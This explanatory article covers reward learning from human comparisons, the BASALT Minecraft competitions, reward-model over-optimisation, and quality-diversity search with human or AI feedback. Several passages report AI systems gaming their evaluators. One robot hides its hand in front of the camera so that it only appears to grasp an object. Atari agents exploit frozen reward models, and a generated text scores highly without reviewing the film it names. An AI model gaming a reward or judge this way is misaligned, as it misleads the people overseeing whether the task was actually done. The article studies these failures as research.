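BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) is a set of four Minecraft tasks used for a competition in 2021 and 2022. The organisers described each task in a few sentences of English, supplied no reward function, and asked people to decide which agents did better. Teams still needed a training signal and could use any method, but the organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, which is commonly done by learning a reward function from people's comparisons.

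### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise a good attempt at a task that they could neither perform themselves nor define in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this ability. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch, so they trained a second neural network to predict what a person would prefer. This network is the reward model, and it supplies the reward during training. Three processes run side by side:

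1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave these much more consistently than numerical scores.

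The reward model assigns a number to every time step. Let R(A) be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning paired comparisons into scores, converts the two sums into a probability:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose clip A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, and clip B has three steps with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training then minimises a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual answer:

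loss if the person picks A = −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31

loss if the person picks B = −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31

Either answer raises the sum for the chosen clip and lowers the sum for the other. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that had been given to the clip the person didn't pick, which is 0.27 if they pick A and 0.73 if they pick B. After many comparisons, steps that tend to appear in preferred clips have high predicted rewards, even though nobody scored individual steps.

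Adding the same amount to both sums in the formula leaves the probability unchanged, so the zero point of the rewards can't be determined from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards before training on them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. This assumption keeps every prediction below 0.95, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the model.

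### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned to play most of the seven games to some extent but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

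They then trained the one-legged hopper robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no existing reward function. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Meanwhile, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. It multiplied a measure of backward roll by a weighted sum of height, motor activity and backward sliding, with weights they had to choose by hand. The robot trained with this function also flipped, but in their view much less elegantly.

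The backflip is a single behaviour, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback and judged its elegance. But it suits the method well, since anyone can see whether a robot has done one. The researchers also removed hints that could have helped the agent. Normally, an attempt at these robotics tasks ends when the robot falls, and the agent could learn from that rule alone that falling is bad, so they made every attempt the same length.

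A weakness of the learned criterion is that it rewards what looks right to the person watching. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is specification gaming with a human evaluator in place of a formula. Once someone had noticed the problem, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

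### Reward modelling as a research programme

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the technique into a broader plan for making agents act as their users intend. It proposed training a model on a user's feedback to learn what to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to train an agent to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

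Some outcomes are hard for an unaided person to evaluate, such as a novel that takes days to read. For these, Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help with the evaluation. One assistant might summarise the plot and another check the grammar, and the user would then judge the novel from their reports. They warned that the evaluation tasks must together cover everything that matters, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

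Leike and colleagues listed obstacles to the plan, including the amount of feedback required and the unreliability of a reward model in situations it has never seen. They said the approach's greatest weakness was arguably that an agent could exploit errors in the reward model. Since then, reward models have become a common tool for training language models to summarise, answer questions and follow instructions. BASALT was an early test of whether similar methods could handle long tasks in a rich visual world.

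### Four tasks in English

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the instructions from the 2022 competition, which amount to the following:

| Task | Instructions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave and end the attempt inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
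| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Next to a village house, build a pen holding at least two animals of one kind | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, and give a brief tour | 12 minutes |

An agent sees only the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse. In the waterfall task, the agent's picture is whatever is on the screen when it ends the attempt, because Minecraft has no camera.

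It would be easy to write a program that detects flowing water, but much harder to write one that detects a beautiful waterfall. The organisers described the tasks in English, so they could just use the word "beautiful". They still had to anticipate shortcuts. The instructions forbid digging down from the surface to reach a cave, and the ban on harming the village comes with examples: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The house task includes a tour so that the judges can see all the walls and the roof. These additions resemble the patches that a designer makes to a reward function, except that a human reader can apply their intent to cases the organisers did not list.

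The organisers also supplied recordings of people doing the tasks, which show much that the instructions omit. According to the thesis *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), teams in 2021 received 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, some of them unsuccessful. In 2022 the organisers provided more than 600 hours of recordings.

The organisers reran the training program submitted with each leading agent to check that it had produced that agent. They allowed four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. The feedback could take any form that a person familiar with Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes of instruction. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the original proposal, lists efficient use of such feedback among the competition's main aims.

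### How people's choices became scores

A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and decided which had done better, or called it a draw. The TrueSkill rating system converted thousands of these judgments into a score for each agent on each task. Like the Elo system in chess, it estimates skill from wins and losses. It also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, so ratings change faster for new agents than for established ones.

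The organisers then put the tasks on a common scale. If x is an agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on it, then:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

The lower limit of 1 on σ prevents tiny differences from deciding the result. Suppose all the agents fail to build a house in much the same way, so that σ is only 0.15. Without the limit, an agent rated 0.3 above the mean would get a normalised score of 2.0, enough to dominate its average over the four tasks. With the limit, it gets 0.3.

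A score of zero therefore means average for the group, and an agent can score above zero without completing the task. Scores from different years are not comparable because the groups differed.

### 2021: a reward model that predicted well and changed nothing

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* reports that three finished well ahead of the rest: KAIROS with an average score of 0.67, obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The organisers' baseline, which imitated the demonstrations, scored −0.21.

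KAIROS divided each task into stages by hand and wrote a state machine, a set of rules for switching from one stage to the next. It also trained an image classifier on about 82,000 labelled pictures to recognise features such as caves, water and animals. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the attempt when the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. The agent learned to navigate through imitation learning. Almost all of KAIROS's lead came from the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81, and it was close to average on the other three tasks.

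Obsidian built far less knowledge of the tasks into its agent. It used the same imitation method for all four tasks, with a network that could remember earlier moments. This memory helped the agent stay near its waterfall after placing it, whereas agents without memory tended to wander off.

The NotYourRL team trained a reward model on comparisons between clips. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training the agent with it did not visibly improve the agent. The team's final entry used only imitation, so its third place is not evidence for or against learned rewards.

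The labels explain much of this. The team ran short of time and generated them automatically, using three rules:

- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats a clip from a policy that acts at random.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats one from earlier.

A model can predict such labels from features unrelated to waterfalls. Smooth camera movements might be enough to identify a human player, and a half-built wall might be enough to identify a late clip. The 80 percent therefore measures how well the model reproduced the three rules, not how well it predicted anyone's preferences. The team suspected that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

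Automatic labels can still be useful as a supplement. NotYourRL adapted its method from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which added labels favouring demonstrations to a larger set of genuine comparisons. The extra labels improved results in three games where exploration is difficult, but worsened them in Breakout, where the human demonstrations were poor.

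The 2021 rules allowed ten hours of human feedback during training, but none of the top teams used it. People judged these teams' agents only after training, so their judgements did not guide the search.

### 2022: scripts beat learned preferences again

In 2022, the organisers tried to encourage more use of feedback. They gave teams VPT (Video PreTraining), a foundation model from OpenAI that could already move around and explore Minecraft, and invited them to refine it. The table shows some of the average scores, with two expert human players and a random agent for comparison.

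| Entry | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | | 2.43 |
| Human player 1 | | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | hand-written scripts with trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | copies actions from similar moments in demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite | imitation with hand-coded changes of behaviour | 0.06 |
| Imitation baseline | VPT trained further on the demonstrations | −0.32 |
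| KAIROS | imitation plus a reward model learned from comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | intended to learn from preferences, still in development | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

GoUp's programmers noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a suitable target and then does something there. They labelled images themselves to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and wrote scripts for much of the rest. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors.

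So even without a reward function, the winners in both years relied on people to spell out the structure of the task by hand. GoUp and KAIROS did this in the agent's program, by listing the stages of a good attempt and the signs that a stage was finished. A script for building one kind of house may well be easier to write than a formula that scores every possible house. But people have to write a new script for each task, and learning from feedback was supposed to save them that work.

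The two entries built around preferences scored slightly below plain imitation. KAIROS abandoned the approach that had won the year before and developed a new algorithm that combined imitation with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of videos. KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software. The competition's advisers awarded both teams research prizes for their ideas.

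The judges also answered more detailed questions, because a single score doesn't show which parts of a task an agent did well. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains their answers. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. A program that only checked for a waterfall would have missed this. No trained agent outperformed the human players on any of the factors judged.

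### What two small contests can settle

The gap between the human players and every agent is too large to be due to chance. The preference-based entries differ from the imitation baseline by 0.04 (KAIROS) and 0.06 (KABasalt), far too little to establish that learning from preferences made an agent worse. In 2021, the organisers thought repeating the judging might well have changed the order of the top three, whose scores were further apart than that. KAIROS scored higher than the baseline on caves and houses and lower on waterfalls and animal pens.

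Close results were hard to judge, and in 2021 judges declared a draw in 80 percent of comparisons. In 2022 the figure fell to between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the task. The organisers had by then switched from a small group of contractors to online workers who had to justify each answer, which could explain some of the drop.

Ten hours is also very little feedback for tasks of this length. The 2022 judges took 273 hours to make 3,049 comparisons, more than five minutes each, partly because of the extra questions. At that rate, ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons, or fewer than 30 per task. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered in three to five seconds, which would allow roughly 9,000 comparisons in the same time. But they were watching clips of a second or two, which are too short to show whether a house suits its village.

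A low score can mean that either the criterion or the learning failed. The thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes some of the imitation baseline's difficulties to its short memory, which kept it from carrying out long plans. An agent that forgets it has already placed the water will struggle even with a perfect reward model. The two contests mainly show that a few months' work on a modest computing budget was not enough to make preference learning competitive with scripts. They also show that people can rank attempts at a task from a short English description, so the success test worked, but the teams had trouble turning it into a search signal.

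### Over-optimising a learned reward

NotYourRL's reward model had no visible effect. But when a reward model does affect the agent, a policy trained hard enough on it will start to exploit its errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it means the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls.

Ibarz and colleagues deliberately induced reward hacking by taking reward models from successful Atari runs, freezing them, and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and the true game score fell sharply as the predicted reward rose. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they collected feedback only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

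Continuing to collect feedback usually fixed this in Atari, because people could mark down an exploit as soon as it appeared. But some annotators tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped the agent in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Measuring it with people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so a large reward model played the part of the human and its scores counted as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. One way to do this is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how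 far the resulting answers have shifted from the original model's. The true reward then followed this curve:

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve rises, peaks at d = α / (2β) and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it runs as follows:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
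| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is then no better than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the formula was slightly different, but the results also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. That threshold may not carry over to Minecraft, but it suggests that the ten-hour limit is tight.

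Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that adjust a language model directly to fit people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

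More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the most that M comparisons can achieve in a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

average gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

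The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by no more than about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, while a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the maximum gain by only 38 percent.

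The formula can also help decide when to stop optimising the policy, since moving it further than the data term supports brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the general pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a large reward model, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. But human judges can make consistent errors, as with the robot that appeared to grasp an object, and training on more such judgements would only reinforce the error.

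### Agents on these tasks since 2022

Some of the clearest recent progress on BASALT itself comes from a method that has no reward function and no reward model. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduce Mirror, which splits the agent into two networks. One is a video planner that generates the next few frames of what a competent player would see. The other works out which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. The agent learns as follows:

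1. The planner generates frames showing the next part of the task.
2. The second network guesses the actions, and the agent carries them out with some random variation.
3. Whatever happens on the screen, the second network trains on the result, since it now knows which actions led to which frames.
4. The planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

The agent learns what its actions do even from failed attempts. The random variation matters when the agent gets stuck, for instance the first time it has to mine a block. The planner keeps proposing the same next step until the agent takes the right action by chance, which it can then learn.

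Ryu and colleagues trained the planner on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video and then on the BASALT demonstrations. After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror had the highest success rate of the methods compared on FindCave and MakeWaterfall. Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first method to complete the waterfall task through learned behaviour, without classifiers or hard-coded actions. If they are right, many of the agents ranked in 2021 and 2022 were compared on a waterfall task that none of them had completed.

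Mirror specifies a beautiful waterfall with videos of people making waterfalls. The policy therefore has no score to over-optimise, but the agent also has no way to rank one waterfall above another. It also depends on a planner that already encodes how an expert would proceed. A success rate does not measure how attractive the waterfalls were, which would require human comparisons like those of 2022.

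General-purpose agents have also improved at Minecraft, though recent tests mostly use goals that a program can check. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had current models play from screenshots while the game kept running. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 30.3 out of 100 on eight stages of the survival game and completed none. When the researchers paused the game while it was thinking and replaced the screen, keyboard and mouse with text descriptions and simple commands, it averaged 81.0 and completed five. Its main difficulties were therefore seeing, controlling and reacting, and much less understanding the task. That is encouraging for tasks specified in English, but a goal such as collecting blaze rods leaves far less room for interpretation than building a house in the style of a village.

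### Rubrics and model judges

An alternative to a single overall verdict is a rubric, which assigns points to separate criteria. *EviCraft* (2026), for example, scores Minecraft survival on 22 milestones worth 10 to 300 points each, and a program checks each milestone against the state of the game. *MineCEraft* (2026) uses fixed rules to grade structures that language-model agents build from written instructions. Such rubrics are easy to apply and inspect, and they suit tasks that somebody has already broken down into checkable parts.

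People still have to specify success by hand when they choose the criteria and points. In LiveCraft, points depend only on the milestones an agent has reached, so dying doesn't directly lower its score. On the survival stages, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27.7, close behind Claude Opus 5.5, even though it died an average of 27 times per stage and Opus died 8.6 times. Leaving deaths out of the score is reasonable for a benchmark like LiveCraft, which reports them separately, but the same rubric would do little to discourage reckless play if it were used as a training reward.

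A person or a model has to grade criteria that no program can check. The detailed questions in the 2022 BASALT judging served as a rubric for people, and the answers showed that GoUp made waterfalls successfully but chose poor locations and photographed them badly. The weight given to each factor also matters. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on every factor except causing little harm, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. A rubric that gave most of its points for avoiding damage would score that agent above a builder that occasionally knocks down a fence.

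Models are beginning to take over this kind of grading. Xie and colleagues mention MCU, an earlier Minecraft benchmark that uses a vision-language model to score agents against written criteria. A model can grade far more attempts than a person could, which would relieve the shortage of feedback in BASALT, but its grades need checking. *VoyagerVision* (2025) tested agents on building simple structures such as a wall, a staircase and a pyramid. For some of these, the results table lists two different success rates, one according to the critic model and one based on what the agent had actually built.

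Splitting a judgement into criteria may make a model's mistakes easier to find, because a person can check one criterion at a time, but it does not prevent a policy from exploiting those mistakes. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues used reward models that give one overall score, so they do not show how much optimisation a rubric can withstand. The warning from Leike and colleagues about dividing up an evaluation applies directly to rubrics, because the agent is free to neglect whatever the list omits. For example, a village house without a door could get full marks under a rubric that covered only materials, size and location.

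Rubrics and comparisons also assume that attempts can be ranked from better to worse. A village can have many good houses that look nothing alike, and a search for them also requires information about which differences people notice.

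## Quality-diversity with human and AI feedback: learning which differences matter

People can often see that two things are alike without being able to say why. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use this ability to replace the hand-written behaviour descriptor. Their method, QDHF, learns a descriptor from people's judgements of which solutions are similar. The rest of MAP-Elites stays the same, so a designer still has to supply the score that determines which solution is kept in each cell.

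### From judgments to a grid

QDHF works as follows:

1. Pick three solutions, A, B and C, and ask a judge whether B or C is more similar to A.
2. Turn each solution into a list of numbers called features. For a picture, an existing neural network can supply them.
3. Compute two weighted sums of the features. These two numbers are the descriptor.
4. Adjust the weights so that solutions the judge considers similar get similar descriptors.
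5. Run MAP-Elites on a grid with these two numbers as its axes.
6. From time to time, ask about solutions from the current archive, adjust the weights again and sort the archive into the new grid.

Suppose the judge says that B is more similar to A. If D is the distance between two descriptors and m is a fixed margin, step 4 minimises:

loss = max{0, m + D(A, B) − D(A, C)}

With a margin of 1 and distances of 2.0 to B and 2.5 to C, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. B is already closer than C, which matches the judge's choice, but training keeps moving B closer or C further away until the gap reaches 1 and the loss is zero. If the judge had chosen C, the loss would be 1 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 1.5.

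Step 6 is there because the first questions are about random solutions. Most of these are poor, and the differences between them may not be the ones that matter later. Ding and colleagues updated the weights four times, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 percent of the run, using a quarter of the judgments each time.

The answers don't determine the grid's orientation, because rotating it leaves every distance the same. The two axes therefore have no names, although a person can sometimes guess their meaning. In a search for pictures of a bear in a national park, the bear got smaller along one axis and the landscape went from rocky to green along the other.

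### An arm and a maze with a simulated judge

In the first two experiments, a program replaced the human judge. One task used a simulated robot arm with ten joints that moved in a plane, and the score favoured postures that bent the joints by similar amounts. The program rated two postures as similar if they put the tip of the arm in nearby places. In the other task, a deceptive maze, it rated two robots as similar if they stopped near each other. It provided 1,000 judgments for the arm and 200 for the maze.

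Ding and colleagues compared QDHF with four versions of AURORA, which learns a descriptor without judgments, and with a version of QDHF that used all its judgments on random solutions at the start. They also ran MAP-Elites with the true positions as its descriptor. They scored every method by sorting its solutions into the same grid of true positions, once for everything found during the run and once for the final archive. The table shows QD scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For AURORA, each column gives the score of the best version.

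| Descriptor | Arm, whole run | Arm, final archive | Maze, whole run | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| All judgments at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the arm task, spreading the judgments over the run accounted for most of the improvement, and QDHF found nearly as much as the search that knew the true positions. The maze results are weaker, since QDHF's lead over AURORA was about as large as the variation between runs and its final archive was no better than the others. A learned grid can help a search explore but still discard many of the solutions the search finds, because it puts some different solutions in the same cell.

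Both tasks also suited the method because people had already prepared useful features, and the method only had to learn the right combination of them from the judgments. For the arm, the features were the sines and cosines of each segment's direction, and the position of the tip is a weighted sum of these. For the maze, the features were the robot's positions throughout the attempt, including the last one.

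Ding and colleagues simulated judging errors in the arm task by reversing some of the answers at random. With 5 percent reversed, the final archive's score barely changed. With 20 percent reversed, it fell from 56.4 to 35.4, still above the 31.8 reached with error-free judgments collected entirely at the start. But random errors partly cancel out, while a judge who consistently overlooks something would keep distorting the grid in the same direction.

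### Images and a model of human judgment

The third experiment had no true descriptor to recover. It used QDHF to find varied pictures for a text prompt by searching for starting noise for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image. A second model, CLIP, supplied the features and the quality score, which measured how well a picture matched the prompt.

People did not answer the similarity questions during this search either. A model called DreamSim supplied 10,000 judgments instead. Its developers had trained it on about 20,000 sets of three images in which people had marked the more similar pair. The search therefore relied on general human judgments of visual similarity, collected beforehand from people looking at other images.

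As a baseline, Ding and colleagues generated 2,000 images from random noise and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. Over 100 prompts that each named a single subject, the average CLIP score was about the same for QDHF (68.5) and the baseline (67.6). The average distance between images was 0.517 for QDHF and 0.405 for the baseline. They measured this distance with DreamSim, which also guided QDHF's search, so QDHF had an advantage on this measure.

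The researchers also ran a blind study, which doesn't have this problem, with 50 online workers for each prompt. The workers found QDHF's set of pictures more diverse in 67 percent of answers and the comparison set more diverse in 25 percent. They preferred QDHF's set in 58 percent and the comparison set in 32 percent. Variety also helped with prompts such as "a brown car and a red clock", where Stable Diffusion tends to make the car red too. Workers judged QDHF's set more accurate in 53 percent of answers and the comparison set more accurate in 41 percent.

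QDHF did less well on two prompts. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most workers thought QDHF's pictures were more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set, and some said they liked pictures that kept to the subject. For an urban downtown, QDHF produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim had not learned to tell cityscapes apart.

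### DivHF and the number of questions

In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, DivHF, at the same time as QDHF. The judge again sees three solutions but picks both the most similar pair and the most different pair. Each reply therefore ranks all three pairs, whereas a reply in QDHF compares only two pairs. DivHF trains on these replies with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that uses similarities in place of rewards. Its descriptor is a neural network that takes the robot's whole movement as input, so it needs less feature preparation than QDHF did.

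The judge was again a program, which compared four simulated walking robots by how long each foot touched the ground. It answered 25,000 questions before the search began. The table shows the resulting QD scores in thousands. The QDHF column uses QDHF's loss inside DivHF's set-up, without the updates during search that had helped a lot on the arm.

| Body | Autoencoder, no judgments | QDHF's loss | DivHF | Foot contact itself |
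|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 749 | 784 | 853 | 2,550 |
| Walker2D | 210 | 372 | 354 | 700 |
| Ant | 26 | 266 | 279 | 797 |
| Humanoid | 289 | 212 | 350 | 725 |

DivHF beat the autoencoder on every body, but the hand-written descriptor scored two to three times as high as DivHF. On new sets of three movements, DivHF ranked all the pairs correctly 31 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the body, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Better prediction did not always produce a better search. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF ranked only 35 percent of the sets correctly, compared with 56 percent for the full version, yet it reached a QD score of 1,368. Ding and colleagues had found a close link between prediction accuracy and search quality on the arm and proposed using accuracy to decide when there are enough judgments, but the HalfCheetah result suggests some caution about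 that.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DivHF needs too many answers. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 25,000 answers would take 21 to 35 hours, more than twice the ten hours that BASALT allowed. Judging three gaits also probably takes longer than judging two short clips.

### What a similarity judgment specifies

A judge who compares solutions doesn't have to name dimensions or know what a good solution looks like. This should be easier than writing a descriptor or ranking attempts by quality, although neither team measured how hard people find it. In CoastRunners, nobody would have needed to suspect in advance that the score might not reward finishing. Anyone shown a boat circling in a lagoon and two boats on the course would see which boat was different. With features that recorded the boats' routes, the archive could then have kept a boat that finished the race,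 if the search found one.

The judgments only change how the features are weighted, so they can't recover a difference the features leave out, such as how noisy a gait is. The question is also ambiguous, because two village houses might have the same roof but very different sizes. A person who judges by roof in one answer and by size in the next gives the method conflicting instructions, and two people may consistently disagree. The simulated judges in the robot experiments always applied a single rule, so those experiments don't show how well the methods would handle such conflicts.

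A wrong score misdirects the whole search, while a wrong descriptor groups unlike solutions in one cell, where the search keeps only the one with the highest score. When speed is the score, a quiet gait that shares a cell with a noisy but faster one is discarded. Judgments of similarity therefore reduce how much the designer has to specify about variety, but not about quality. Forward speed can serve as the quality score for a walking robot, but a story has no equally simple measure.

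### A language model as judge of quality and kind

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, have a language model judge both how good a text is and what kind of text it is. Their method, QDAIF, also uses a language model to write the texts:

1. Start the archive with texts that grow out of three hand-written examples.
2. Put a few texts from the archive into a prompt, and have a model write another in the same vein.
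3. Ask a second model whether the new text is a good one on the required topic. The more probability it gives to "yes" over "no", the higher the quality score, up to 1.
4. Ask the same model about the kind of text, for example whether a story is a romance or a horror story. The probabilities of the two answers give its place on the axis.
5. Store or discard the text by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

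The designer writes these questions in plain English but still makes some technical choices. Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in probability did not correspond to equal changes in the text, so they set the widths of the 20 cells by hand. One cell near the middle ran from 0.2 to 0.5, and the last ran from 0.995 to 1.

They tested QDAIF on opinion pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based food, and on short stories about a spy and a politician. The opinions varied from negative to positive, and the stories varied by genre, by how happily they ended, or by both. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations. QDAIF achieved higher QD scores than prompting with the three fixed examples, searching at random, or searching for quality alone. But the model that calculated these scores had also guided QDAIF's search, so the researchers asked people to read some of the texts.

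### What the readers thought

Six readers, drawn from the research team and its colleagues, rated the texts from 1 to 5 and sorted them into kinds without knowing which method had produced each text. Two readers read each text. The table shows their average ratings across the opinions and the two sets of stories that varied along one axis. The human QD score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the ratings with the number of kinds the readers recognised.

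| Method | Human QD score | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed examples | 0.767 | 4.1 |
| Same examples in shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.5 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.3 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.5 |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.9 |

By this measure, QDAIF did about as well as prompting a model with three good examples. It did better on both sets of stories and much worse on the opinions, where its texts tended to repeat phrases such as "I would rather eat scrambled eggs". Each method supplied only five texts per task, so small differences mean little. The hand-written examples mattered a great deal. When QDAIF started from texts the model had written without them, its human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383. Those three examples, rather than the question about quality, apparently supplied much of the specification of a good text.

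The model was more reliable at recognising kinds of text. It agreed with a reader 73 percent of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same label, the model agreed with them 82 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time when that label was one of the two extremes rather than "neutral". So most of its disagreements were about texts that people also found hard to classify.

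Bradley and colleagues also tried poetry. GPT-4 wrote the poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into five forms and five moods. QDAIF had a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for repeatedly asking GPT-4 for a poem. But asking GPT-4 directly for a random form and mood, such as a dark limerick, worked as well as the best version of QDAIF. If a designer can name every kind of output and the model can write each one on request, a search may add little.

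The designer still has to name the kinds, and a poor choice can spoil the results. When the axis ran from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters. The researchers suggest asking a language model to propose new axes during the search. As a first step, they wrote a second axis themselves and added it halfway through a run, which gave nearly the same QD score as using both axes from the beginning.

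### When a high score stops meaning a good text

The readers' ratings generally rose with the model's quality score, but not among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some of these texts had features that made the model output "yes" without making them better to read.

An extreme example comes from an earlier version of the work, described in *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a post by Aleph Alpha, the German AI company whose models the researchers used. The task was to write reviews of the film *Die Hard*, and the quality score measured how close a text was in meaning to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, the winning entry in one of the most positive cells was "This is review for the movie Die Hard", which matches the phrase almost perfectly but doesn't review the film.

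This early score measured how close a text was to a phrase, without asking a model for its opinion. The later paper compared the two approaches on the opinion pieces, and asking a model worked better with all four versions of the search. With the best-performing version, readers rated the texts 4.3 out of 5 on average when the score came from asking a model, and 2.1 when it measured closeness to a phrase. Asking a model is clearly better, but the ratings above 0.995 indicate that it has a milder form of the same weakness.

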